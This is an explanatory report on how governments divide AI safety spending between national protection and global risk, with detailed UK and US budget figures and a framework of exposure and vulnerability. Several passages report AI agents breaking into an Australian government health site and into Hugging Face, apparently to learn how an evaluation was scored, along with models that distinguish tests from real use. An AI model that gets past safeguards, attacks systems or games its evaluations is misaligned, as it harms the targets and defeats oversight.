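# How governments divide AI safety money between national protection and global risk reduction

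## What governments are dividing, and what domestic and global mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety spending is public money for research, model evaluation, standards and incident response meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. A national government usually raises and spends this money and answers to its own voters for the result, but the risks often cross borders. Companies in a few countries build the most capable AI models, people almost everywhere use them, and an attack or malfunction that starts in one country can cause damage in another. A government with a fixed AI safety budget therefore has to decide how much to spend on protecting its own residents and how much on reducing risks that many countries share.

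Some governments do much of this work through an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and does or funds safety research. The official names vary. Britain's is called the AI Security Institute, and Australia's is called the AI Safety Institute.

### What the money buys

Part of the AI safety money pays for research. Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems act as people intend. In February 2026 the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the first grants from the Alignment Project, a fund of about £27 million set up by the British institute. The grants went to 60 projects in 8 countries. The fund includes private and foreign money. OpenAI put in £5.6 million, and Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*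 lists Canadian and Australian public bodies among the other backers. Safety research also covers more than alignment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, has chapters on assessing risk and on designing and verifying trustworthy systems.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do and how it behaves. In April 2026 the British institute evaluated Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

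Standards turn such findings into written rules that many organisations can follow. Britain and Canada agreed in October 2026 to work on compatible AI security standards, so that both can recognise the same good practice. Their joint statement appeared in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

Incident response is what a government does after something has gone wrong. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, broke into an Australian government website that holds health statistics. Emails and texts in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show delays and worries in Canberra. The government ordered a rapid review and in November accepted all 18 of its recommendations. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the recommendations say officials should consider reporting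 duties, but set no rule or start date. On that account, CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* overstated the outcome by describing it as compulsory incident reporting for AI companies.

Finally, some of the money helps other countries. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* announced a May 2026 agreement under which the British and Australian institutes share research findings and evaluation practice and may exchange staff.

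### Harms with a short reach and a long one

The harms this work is meant to prevent range from theft from a server to the end of human control over advanced AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which independent experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on jobs and human autonomy. Malicious use includes cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use AI in their operations. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological or chemical weapons.

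The report uses "loss of control" for malfunctions in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In February 2026 the report judged that the systems of the day lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. The Australian breach four months later falls far short of that definition, since it involved one website and not a permanent loss of control, but an AI system did get past its developer's safeguards during training and hack a foreign government.

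Severity is separate from cause. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) ranks harms from local ones, such as a regional power cut, through catastrophic ones, which affect roughly 10% of the world's population but allow recovery, to existential ones, from which humanity could never recover its full potential. The catastrophic category is based on the number of people affected, while a stricter definition of global catastrophe requires an event that kills a large part of humanity. A cyberattack that froze the banks of several large countries could meet the first definition without coming near the second. A budget official who combines one author's probability with another's death toll should check that both authors mean the same event.

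### Home-only work and shared work

Two responses to software flaws in October 2026 differed in how widely they could protect people. Security firms using AI models had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that one firm estimates runs about 70% of the world's websites. The Korea Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026) reports that the French cybersecurity agency asked local authorities to take their sites offline, including the Paris police site. Meanwhile, PHP's volunteer developers released a fix.

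Taking French sites offline is **home-only work**: safety work whose benefits stay almost wholly inside the paying country. Repairing PHP is **shared work**, which lowers risk for people in many countries, whoever pays for it. (In this case OpenAI paid for the audit that first found the flaws. The distinction is the same when a government pays.)

Domestic work was still necessary after the shared work produced a fix, because someone in each country has to install it. A week after the fix came out, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported attacks on targets in four countries, 24 compromised firewalls, and a breach of a network linked to the US government.

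A **spillover** is a benefit or harm that falls on people outside the country that caused it. The PHP fix had a beneficial spillover for everyone who runs the language, while the Australian breach was a harmful spillover.

Economists call much of what shared work produces a **public good**, meaning something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that is hard to stop anyone from using. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) uses these two tests to sort goods into four types. An oil reserve fails both, so it is a private good. Ocean fish stocks are open to all but run down with use, which makes them a common good. A satellite network is a club good because its owner can keep people out, but an extra user leaves no less for the others. A stable climate passes both tests, so it is a public good.

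Blomquist and colleagues point out that the inputs to AI safety are scarce. An engineer who spends the week testing one model cannot spend it on another, and computing power and grant money are limited in the same way. The resulting knowledge can be shared without being used up, because a hundred countries can use a test method as easily as one. But a government can also keep the method secret, and it may have a legitimate reason to. Some safety techniques also make AI systems more capable, so publishing them may help a rival. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) stresses that certain safety advances give little competitive edge, and that countries could share them much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. Both claims can be true of different safety work.

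So a project's subject does not determine whether it is home-only or shared. Britain is setting up a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses in its critical infrastructure, as Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports. If its staff find a hole in how one British water company has set up its network, closing it helps Britain. Suppose instead that the hole is in software that water companies use worldwide. Telling the software's maker would be shared work, while patching British systems and telling nobody would be home-only and leave foreigners exposed.

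### Place, beneficiary and control

The words "domestic" and "global" obscure three separate questions: where the government spends the money, who benefits from the work, and who controls it. Projects are domestic in one of these respects and global in another more often than one might expect. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab may be both. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in The Straits Times, calls it a "national" lab, while the minister responsible, quoted in Eastern Eye, expects it to become a "major new global institution".

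| Case | Where the money goes | Who benefits | Who controls the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A national institute publishes its test methods | Home | Anyone able to use them | The paying government |
| A grant to a foreign university for secret defensive work | Abroad | Residents of the paying country | The paying government, by contract |
| A contribution to an international body | Wherever the body works | Usually many countries, sometimes only members | Members jointly, or independent experts |

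An example of the first case is Inspect, a software toolkit for testing AI models, which the British institute released under an open licence in May 2024. According to the government's announcement, *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*, it is free for start-ups, academics, AI developers and other governments to use. The institute has since published a guide to the rest of its testing set-up so that other organisations can build their own. The AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reports that more than 240 people have contributed to Inspect and that a companion collection holds over 200 ready-made tests. Other government institutions also use the toolkit.

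British taxpayers paid for this software and a British ministry runs it, so the spending is entirely domestic in place and control. But a tester in Nairobi can download it, and its benefits may be among the most global of any government purchase.

This claim is tentative because the figures come from the institute itself and measure use, not risk avoided. The International AI Safety Report also warns that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in the world, and that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Testers who adopt a shared method also adopt its blind spots, and those without computing power or trained colleagues get less from a free toolkit than a rich institute does.

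For the second case, imagine a defence ministry that pays a university abroad to build a tool for spotting AI-run intrusions in the ministry's own networks, under a contract that forbids publication. The spending would look international in the budget, and the foreign country would gain some salaries and trained people, but the protection would go to the ministry's country. The benefit probably won't stay there for ever. Blomquist and colleagues expect safety knowledge to spread through the field eventually, even where intellectual property rules delay it. Governments can also share information with a few partners without publishing it. Britain and Canada plan to pass sensitive reports through Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. That makes the information a club good, available only to those five countries.

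Contributing to an international body mainly changes who controls the work. The International AI Safety Report has advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, and its writers had full discretion over the content, so no single government could dictate a finding. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) goes further and proposes giving the United Nations' scientific panel on AI a guiding and coordinating role. But an international body can still reserve some benefits for its members, so contributing to one is not always a purely global option. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) sketches a joint safety project that would produce both a public good, in the safety findings it published, and a club good, in the commercially valuable inventions that its member states would own or license on good terms.

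Official reasons for spending are a poor guide to whether it serves domestic or global ends. The British government justified its latest package by the need to protect British infrastructure, services and businesses, but part of the package goes to the institute that gives its tools away. A programme with purely domestic aims may also shape international standards later. Blomquist and colleagues note that nuclear, aviation and food safety all began largely with local or national rules, which later fed into international ones.

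### Expected benefit and marginal benefit

Knowing who benefits is not enough to set a budget. An official also needs to know how much the next million buys.

The **expected benefit** of safety work is the fall in the probability of a harm, multiplied by the size of the harm:

expected benefit = (chance before − chance after) × loss

The **marginal benefit** is the extra expected benefit from one more unit of spending. In a made-up example, a country's hospital records face a 10% chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that would cost €200 million, and each security team costs €1 million a year.

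| Teams | Chance of attack | Marginal benefit of the last team |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | – |
| 1 | 6% | €8 million |
| 2 | 5% | €2 million |
| 3 | 4.8% | €0.4 million |

A country that considers only its own benefit should fund two teams, because the third costs €1 million and brings an expected benefit of only €0.4 million. The average obscures this loss, since all three teams together cost €3 million and bring €10.4 million, or about €3.5 million each.

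If the third team publishes its methods and hospitals abroad avoid €3 million in expected losses as a result, the team's worldwide marginal benefit is €3.4 million, against the same €1 million cost. Its domestic benefit is still €0.4 million, so whether to hire the team depends on whether the government counts the €3 million abroad.

The example of that third team already contains most of the larger decision, and the order in which an official takes the steps matters. Current government spending comes first, because the value of another million depends on how much is already being spent. The next step is to look at how AI risk is distributed across countries, which determines how much of the benefit goes to people at home and how much to people abroad. Whether the benefit abroad counts depends on who has standing, meaning whose gains and losses are included in the analysis. With those answers,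 an official can work out what the country should spend purely for its own protection, and then what stays underfunded if every government stops there or waits for others to pay. Only then does it make sense to argue over who should cover the gap, and whether the money should go through a national institute, a partnership of allies or an international body.

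## Taking stock of what governments spend now

A baseline lists what a government already spends on AI safety each year, with each sum entered once under the name of whoever pays it. Building one is difficult because the published figures mix annual budgets with multi-year sums, and public money with gifts from companies. Two careful people can easily reach totals that differ by a factor of three. Britain and the United States show most of the difficulties. Britain has a large and growing institute, but the announcements about it are confusing. The United States has a much smaller one, and Congress has spent much of 2026 discussing how much more funding it needs.

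### Britain's institute and the October package

The British government gave the AI Security Institute £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review, which set departmental budgets. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* lists the money as part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a wider programme that also pays for computing power and support for British AI companies. An opinion column in the Indian newspaper Mint calls the institute the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced AI models and puts its annual budget at about £66 million. The two figures are consistent if the £240 million covers a little over three and a half years. The £66 million figure is less well supported because it comes from a columnist rather than the department's accounts.

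On 24 October 2026, four days before the annual Budget, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced four additions:

- £120 million more for the institute, for testing, research and technical standards.
- £165 million for biosecurity. Of this, £100 million goes to the AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats, and £65 million to disease surveillance and medical countermeasures.
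- £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to defend British networks.
- £70 million for the National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre (NERV), which will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy.

The two cyber lines make up the £130 million for cyber defence that Eastern Eye reports.

The announcement attached no period to the £120 million, though it did give one for a smaller item, £23 million "over the next three years" for research on AI's economic effects. The missing period matters a great deal to the baseline. If the new money comes on top of £66 million a year, the institute's annual budget is:

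annual budget = £66 million + (£120 million ÷ number of years)

If the new money is spread over four years, the institute's budget comes to £96 million a year, and over three years it comes to £106 million. If the government plans to spend it all in one year, that year's budget is £186 million. The press release could therefore mean that Britain nearly tripled its institute's budget or that it raised it by less than half.

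The Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the main sums on 28 October. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) lists the £120 million, the £165 million and both cyber lines. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) gives the same figures, describes the £60 million as paying for the first phase of the Cyber Shield, and adds two items that were not in the earlier announcement. One is £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. Britain announced the unit a few months after an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian health statistics site.

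The other new item is £154 million to strengthen cyber defences, which may include some or all of the £130 million for the Cyber Shield and NERV. The whole security package comes to £479 million if it includes all of that money, and £609 million if it includes none. Until the department publishes a breakdown, an official should use both totals.

### The American centre and its disputed budget

The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency within the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it a mandate more focused on national security, and it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 CNA was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Searching budget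 documents for only one of these names will miss the money listed under the others.

For fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026, Congress provided "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement science and "up to $10,000,000" for work through the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal* (2026) shows that the smaller sum is part of the larger one. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the centre also received $10 million in each of the two previous years, so its appropriation stayed flat for three years.

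The American think tank IFP nevertheless gives the centre's current operating budget as $15 million. That figure combines the $10 million appropriation with half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund, for fiscal 2025 and 2026. Congress gave the centre at most $10 million for the year, but with the loan it had roughly $15 million to spend. The loan covered only those two years, so a 2027 baseline of $15 million would include money that has run out. The loan was also meant for developing evaluation tools and good practice in managing AI risk, which IFP acknowledges is a narrower purpose than the centre's present mandate.

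The sums in the argument over the next budget come from different stages of the process, so they are not competing figures for the same thing. An *authorisation* is a law that permits spending up to a stated level, and an *appropriation* is the law that provides the money. Congress can authorise $20 million and then appropriate half of it, or none.

The $20 million figure is a proposed annual authorisation for fiscal 2027 to 2032. It comes from a bill by the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte that would also give the centre a permanent basis in law. The House science committee unanimously approved the bill in June 2026. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but then withdrew it. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), he conceded that nobody could yet know how much the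 centre needed, and expected to have a better idea by the time the bill was ready for the House floor. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but did not want the money to endanger the bill.

The next month, the day after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked the software company Hugging Face, Obernolte told a hearing that the real need was "closer to $100 million a year". The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that the centre could use more, because people who can test these models can easily earn more in private companies. FedScoop reports that the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, had already said she would have supported the withdrawn amendment. There was little open disagreement that the centre needed more money, but considerable uncertainty about how much.

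IFP estimates that the centre needs at least $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration's AI Action Plan asks of it. A minimal version, with basic evaluations and little contact with industry or foreign partners, would cost $26 million. Staff account for much of the cost. IFP assumes about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads, and at that rate $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave almost nothing for computing power. The estimate depends on a judgement about how many of the plan's tasks the centre should take on, and IFP wants a larger centre. But IFP itemises the costs, so a sceptic can remove a task and see how much that saves.

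The president's fiscal 2027 request of $27 million is close to IFP's minimal version. It includes an $11 million base and $16 million for rapid testing of frontier systems, evaluation of Chinese models and assessment of AI progress at home and abroad. Members of the House urged appropriators in April 2026 to fund NIST's AI work in full (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026).

Congress had not settled the centre's funding by mid-November, six weeks into the new fiscal year. The House spending bill, *H.R. 8845* (House Appropriations Committee, 2026), came out of committee on 15 May. The Senate version, dated 12 November, was still a draft awaiting committee markup (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole and no separate sum for the centre. The $27 million is therefore still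 a request. When Congress is late, it usually passes a stopgap law that continues the previous year's rate of spending. Under such a law the centre would have about $10 million and no loan, a third less than the year before.

Even a generous increase for the centre could come at the expense of other NIST work. NIST's June presentation *Budget updates and discussion* (2026) lists funding for the agency's laboratory programmes at $843.9 million in 2026 and $725.4 million in the House's plan for 2027, a cut of 14%. If some of the centre's increase came from other NIST work on AI testing or security, the country's total AI safety spending would rise by less than the centre's budget.

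*Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), in the Russian business daily Vedomosti, reported in November that House Republicans hoped to pass a wider AI bill before 3 January 2027, when a Democratic majority takes over. That bill would return to the $100 million figure, which the centre would receive each year from 2027 to 2029. It would authorise $300 million in total, compared with $120 million over twice as long under the June bill.

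The wider bill appears to be the framework Obernolte was drafting in the summer. Roll Call described that draft as combining a legal basis for the centre with rules that would override many state AI laws. If so, the centre's funding depends on whether Congress agrees to override those laws, which is much more contentious than the centre's budget, and a member who wants better testing may still vote against the bill. As of November, neither the $20 million nor the $100 million belonged in a baseline of current spending.

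### Errors that change the total

The British institute's annual £66 million, about $86 million at an assumed rate of $1.30 to the pound, is between six and nine times the American figure, depending on whether the loan counts. Comparing Britain's £240 million with America's $10 million would make the British institute seem about 31 times as large, but the £240 million covers several years.

Comparisons that scale one country's spending to another's need the same care. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave its centre the same share of the government budget as Britain gives the institute. Such results are proportional to the British figure used, so starting with £240 million instead of £66 million makes them 3.6 times as large. Anyone who repeats the comparison should check which figure it uses. Multi-year cyber budgets also need to be converted to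 annual figures. In April 2026 the UK government (2026) announced £90 million for cyber resilience over three years, which is £30 million a year if spent evenly.

Company credits can be mistaken for public money. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits to use their AI models for free. The headline of Paul's article, *UK to build £300m AI ‘biosecurity lab’ to defend against future pandemics*, adds these to the government's £100 million. The article explains the split, but a reader who takes the public contribution from the headline alone will triple it.

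Credits also differ from cash. The companies set the prices that determine the credits' face value, and may spend much less than that to supply the service. The lab cannot use credits to pay a virologist, and "up to" £200 million commits the companies to no minimum. The credits are still valuable if the lab needs the models, so they should be listed separately from the public total. Listing them also keeps the companies' gifts visible, which matters because the British government tests their products.

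**Relabelling other work as safety.** *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the British technology trade association techUK, counts more than £415 million of the October package as AI security, adding together £120 million for the institute, £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for cyber defence. Only the institute's money, 29% of the total, clearly pays for preventing serious harm from AI systems. The Biosecurity Lab will apply AI to biological threats, many of which would exist without language models. The cyber projects will protect Britain from human hackers as well as AI agents.

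Governments could reasonably count these projects as AI safety spending anyway. AI makes software flaws easier to find, as the PHP episode showed, and it may help people build biological weapons. A government that strengthens its hospitals and networks because it expects such attacks is reducing AI risk, even if the same defences also stop older threats. But if every useful defence counts, the category soon covers all of national security, and a government can claim to have doubled its AI safety spending without hiring anyone to test AI systems.

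A practical test is whether the government would have bought the same thing at the same scale without advanced AI. The answer is no for most of the institute's work, probably yes for routine disease surveillance, and yes for some of NERV. Because NERV is mixed, the best course is to publish both a narrow total and a broad one, and to use the same one every year.

American figures are confused in a similar way. Cummings (2026), in *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, credits the centre with the whole $55 million that Congress set aside for AI research and measurement across NIST, which is at least five and a half times the centre's own appropriation. But counting only the centre's $10 million understates NIST's spending on AI safety, because NIST also works on testing, security and interpretability (the study of how AI models reach their outputs) outside the centre. NIST's total spending on AI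 safety is somewhere between $10 million and $55 million.

Safety money can also appear under an unrelated heading. Britain's October announcement includes £60 million for a government scheme to buy research from AI companies. HM Treasury lists "AI security, assurance and safe adoption" among the scheme's purposes, along with health and care. Part of that money may belong in the baseline, although the scheme's main aim is to support British industry.

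Large announcements often contain smaller ones, so adding them up can count the same money twice. The £240 million for the institute is part of the £2 billion action plan, the £100 million lab is part of the £165 million biosecurity initiative, and a £25 million challenge fund is part of the £60 million Cyber Shield. Governments also announce projects more than once. ITPro notes that the National Cyber Security Centre had first presented the Cyber Shield in May, so someone who adds up a year of press releases could count it twice.

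Joint funds can also cause double counting between countries. If Britain's total includes the whole Alignment Project, while Canada and Australia each list what they paid into it, a world total counts their contributions twice. Recording each payment under the country or company that made it avoids this and keeps private money out of the public total.

NIST's main research account rose by 46%, from $857.2 million in 2025 to $1,249.2 million in 2026, but funding for its laboratory programmes fell by 1.6%, according to NIST. The account also pays for community projects, so a larger account does not necessarily mean more money for the laboratories.

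### The same money by place, beneficiary and control

The table below shows the main spending lines after those corrections, ordered roughly from the work most likely to help people in many countries to the work most likely to help only the country funding it. The beneficiary column is a judgement based on what each project is supposed to do, since several have barely started.

| Budget line | Public money | Place | Likely beneficiaries | Control |
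|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66m a year, plus £120m over an unstated period | Mainly Britain | Many countries, through published tools and findings | British government |
| NIST's AI research outside the centre | At least $45m in fiscal 2026 | US | Many countries, where NIST publishes its methods | US Commerce Department |
| US testing centre (CAISI, later CAISSI) | Up to $10m in fiscal 2026 | US | US residents first; users elsewhere if models become safer | US Commerce Department, with a growing White House role |
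| UK National Agentic Security Unit | £40m, period unstated | Britain | British residents first; others when an incident crosses borders | British government |
| UK biosecurity initiative, including the lab | £165m, period unstated | Britain | British residents first; others if Britain shares warnings and medicines | British government, with company partners |
| UK vulnerability centre (NERV) | £70m, period unstated | Britain | British residents; others when it reports flaws in widely used software | British government |
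| UK National Cyber Shield | £60m for the first phase | Britain | Almost entirely British residents | British government |

The place and control columns hardly vary, because these governments spend nearly all of this money at home and control it themselves. The one notable shift in control is within the United States. In October CNA relayed a report that the Trump administration planned to move three of the American centre's senior officials to the White House. If their salaries move with them, the centre's budget line will no longer show its full cost.

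How much of the money goes to global risk therefore depends almost entirely on who is listed in the beneficiary column. In the £479 million version of the British package, 25% of the money serves people in many countries if only the institute's £120 million counts as shared work. The share rises to 74% if the biosecurity initiative and NERV also count, on the grounds that Britain will pass on warnings about new pathogens and report software flaws to the developers. The difference comes from an assumption about what British officials will do with information they do not yet have. A finance ministry could narrow the range by asking each project's leaders, before funding it, what they intend to publish and whom they will warn.

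The table covers only two countries, so its total is a minimum for world spending. A full baseline needs the same lines for the European Union, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, India and China, and a blank entry should not count as zero. When a testing body is part of a larger agency, as the American centre is, its cost may appear only in that agency's detailed accounts. The British financial year starts in April and the American one in October, so "2026" covers different months in each country.

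At the same assumed exchange rate, the British institute and the American centre, the two countries' main public bodies for testing advanced AI, together cost about $100 million a year before the October increase. IFP calculates that the US Department of War's proposed budget for fiscal 2026, $831 billion, comes to about $95 million an hour. The two bodies' combined annual cost therefore equals about 63 minutes of that budget. Two AI companies have offered a single British laboratory credits with a face value of up to three times the British institute's annual budget.

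## Estimating how AI risk is spread across countries

The share of a safety project's benefit that stays at home depends on where the harm would have fallen without it. Disaster planners break that question into parts. The **hazard** is the dangerous event, including where it starts. **Exposure** is the people and property within its reach, and **vulnerability** is how badly it hurts them. For one country and one kind of event:

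expected harm = chance of the event × people exposed × average harm per exposed person

In a hypothetical case, an AI-run attack launched from one country has a 2% chance each year of knocking out phone payments in two others, while the country where it starts loses nothing. The richer of the two affected countries has 50 million users and a backup system that limits the loss to €20 each. The poorer has 10 million users and no backup, so each user loses €150. The expected harm is €20 million a year in the richer country and €30 million in the poorer one, even though the poorer one has only a fifth as many users.

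### AI beside older global hazards

An asteroid comes from outside every country, and its size determines how widely it causes harm. The object that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 was about 20 metres wide and injured roughly 1,500 people in one region. An asteroid big enough to darken the sky around the world would affect everyone.

Nuclear war would begin with decisions by a few governments. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and the United States and Russia own close to 90% of the warheads. The harm could spread far beyond the targets, because smoke from burning cities might cool the climate and ruin harvests. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite an estimate that famine after a war between those two countries would kill 5.5 billion people on average across the possible outcomes. Shulman expects fewer deaths, though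 still billions, and some researchers doubt the cooling would be so severe.

A pandemic can start almost anywhere. Shulman and Thornley note that both Covid-19 and the 1918 influenza spread to nearly every community. But Christopher Murray and colleagues estimated in The Lancet in 2006 that death rates in the 1918 pandemic differed more than thirtyfold between countries, and that income per head explained much of the difference.

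Climate change has a similar pattern. The United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change found that between 2010 and 2020, death rates from floods, droughts and storms were 15 times as high in highly vulnerable regions as in the least vulnerable ones.

The most capable AI comes from about as few places as nuclear weapons do. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13.

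These figures are a better guide to where accidents will start than to where misuse will. An accident in training will most likely start in the United States or China, but a criminal can start an attack almost anywhere with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public. Anyone can download such a model and run it where the developer cannot see its use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

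António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, prefers to compare AI with climate change. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) quotes him calling the two problems "chapters of the same story, the story of power". President Trump told the same assembly that both dangers were vastly overblown. Guterres's comparison works fairly well for vulnerability, since poorer countries are less able to protect themselves from either problem, but less well for the hazard. Greenhouse gases build up over decades from emissions in every country, and scientists can measure the buildup as it happens. But one company's training run can go wrong within days, and foreign governments may only hear about it afterwards.

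### Where harm started and landed in 2026

The Australian breach started in an American company's training run and reached a Medicare portal that was exposed because it was on the internet. The Straits Times reports that the June break-in came to light only in September.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July attacked a company in their developer's own country, since both companies are based in the United States. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in a cyber evaluation had joined the attack. METR's investigators thought the agents did so mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. If they are right, Hugging Face's nationality did not make it a target, and the agents could have attacked a company in Paris or Bangalore that held the same information. Hugging Face also hosts AI models that developers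 in many countries download. If the agents had tampered with those files, the harm could have spread well beyond the United States.

The PHP flaws in October exposed far more people. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language, had known about an underlying flaw since 2024 but could not find a way to exploit or fix it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) describes how researchers at Calif, a Californian security firm, began an audit with OpenAI's tools on 30 July and found a working attack by 11 August. This made a previously harmless flaw dangerous to all the websites around the world that contained it.

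Governments reacted at almost the same time. The Indian Express' *PHP security alert* (2026) reports that on 21 October India's computer emergency team issued a critical-level warning, while the US National Security Agency advised organisations to take vulnerable systems offline if they could not patch them promptly. A minister told Parliament that Britain had taken 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* cites The Guardian for that figure.

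Vulnerability varied much more than exposure. The PHP developers issued fixes for version 8.2 and later, but not for earlier versions. Affected versions go back to PHP 5.4, which is more than ten years old, according to Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026). Two clinics could therefore have faced the same attack when one had an update to install and the other could only unplug its server or rebuild its website. Clinics that can't afford regular upgrades are more likely to be in the second position, and they exist in rich countries too.

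Advance warning also mattered. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* reports that before the announcement OpenAI and its partners worked with several US government bodies, including the White House, and with unnamed international partners. Governments outside this group started late, and Amazon had detected attempted attacks before the flaws became public. Some private protection crossed national borders, however. The internet company Cloudflare switched on defences for its customers, including those on its free plan, about nine hours before the announcement.

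How much harm followed is still uncertain. The Vanguard USA reported that Cloudflare's chief executive counted millions of attempts within about a day and Amazon's security team described broad exploitation, while the PHP Foundation said it had seen no successful attack. A week later, 24 firewalls were reported compromised, which shows that at least one attack succeeded but gives little indication of how losses compare between countries.

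These incidents are good evidence that harm can occur far from its source, but they don't reliably show which countries suffer most, because the public hears about a breach only if somebody detects and reports it. Australia has officials who investigate intrusions and journalists who obtain their emails. A similar break-in at a health ministry with two IT staff might never be counted. The United Nations panel acknowledges a related bias in research on AI's effects, most of which comes from high-income, English-speaking settings.

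### Exposure and vulnerability often pull in opposite directions

The panel describes the Global South, roughly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, as "disproportionately exposed". Its reasons are reliance on foreign software, limited capacity to withstand and repair damage, and gaps in data that make AI systems work worse in local conditions. Only the reliance on foreign software is exposure in the strict sense. Weak capacity to respond is vulnerability, and an official should distinguish the two because they need different remedies. For example, a small country can train people to restore a hospital's records from a backup, even though it can't write its own operating systems.

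Language is another source of vulnerability, because AI models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. The panel's example is an AI-run scam in East Africa that uses local languages and mobile money, which safeguards designed around other patterns of use could miss. If an institute tests a safeguard only in English and publishes the result, everyone can use it, but it will protect English speakers more than Luganda speakers.

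On the other hand, people in poorer countries use AI less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts use at over half the population in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. About 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to general-purpose AI, compared with 40% in emerging ones. People in richer countries are currently more likely to be harmed through their own use of AI, for example by bad medical advice from a chatbot. That may change quickly. The report's evidence predates December 2025, and by July 2026 the UN panel counted more than a billion weekly users of conversational AI worldwide.

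People who don't use AI can still be harmed by someone else's attack. For example, a farmer who has never used a chatbot is harmed if an AI agent shuts down the bank that handles her payments.

Nobody has good figures for how prepared each country is. The safety report includes a World Economic Forum survey in which 409 people from 57 countries, about seven per country, rated their own country's readiness for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The survey measures perceptions rather than how systems perform under attack. The UN panel says that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. National income is therefore only a rough substitute for preparedness.

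### When everyone's risk is equal

Risk per person varies most for **local attacks and accidents**. The chance that an AI agent breaks into a particular hospital depends on the hospital's software, its staff and which of its systems are connected to the internet. A national average can hide large differences between a capital's main hospital and a rural clinic. Officials estimating these risks need data for each sector rather than a world total divided by population.

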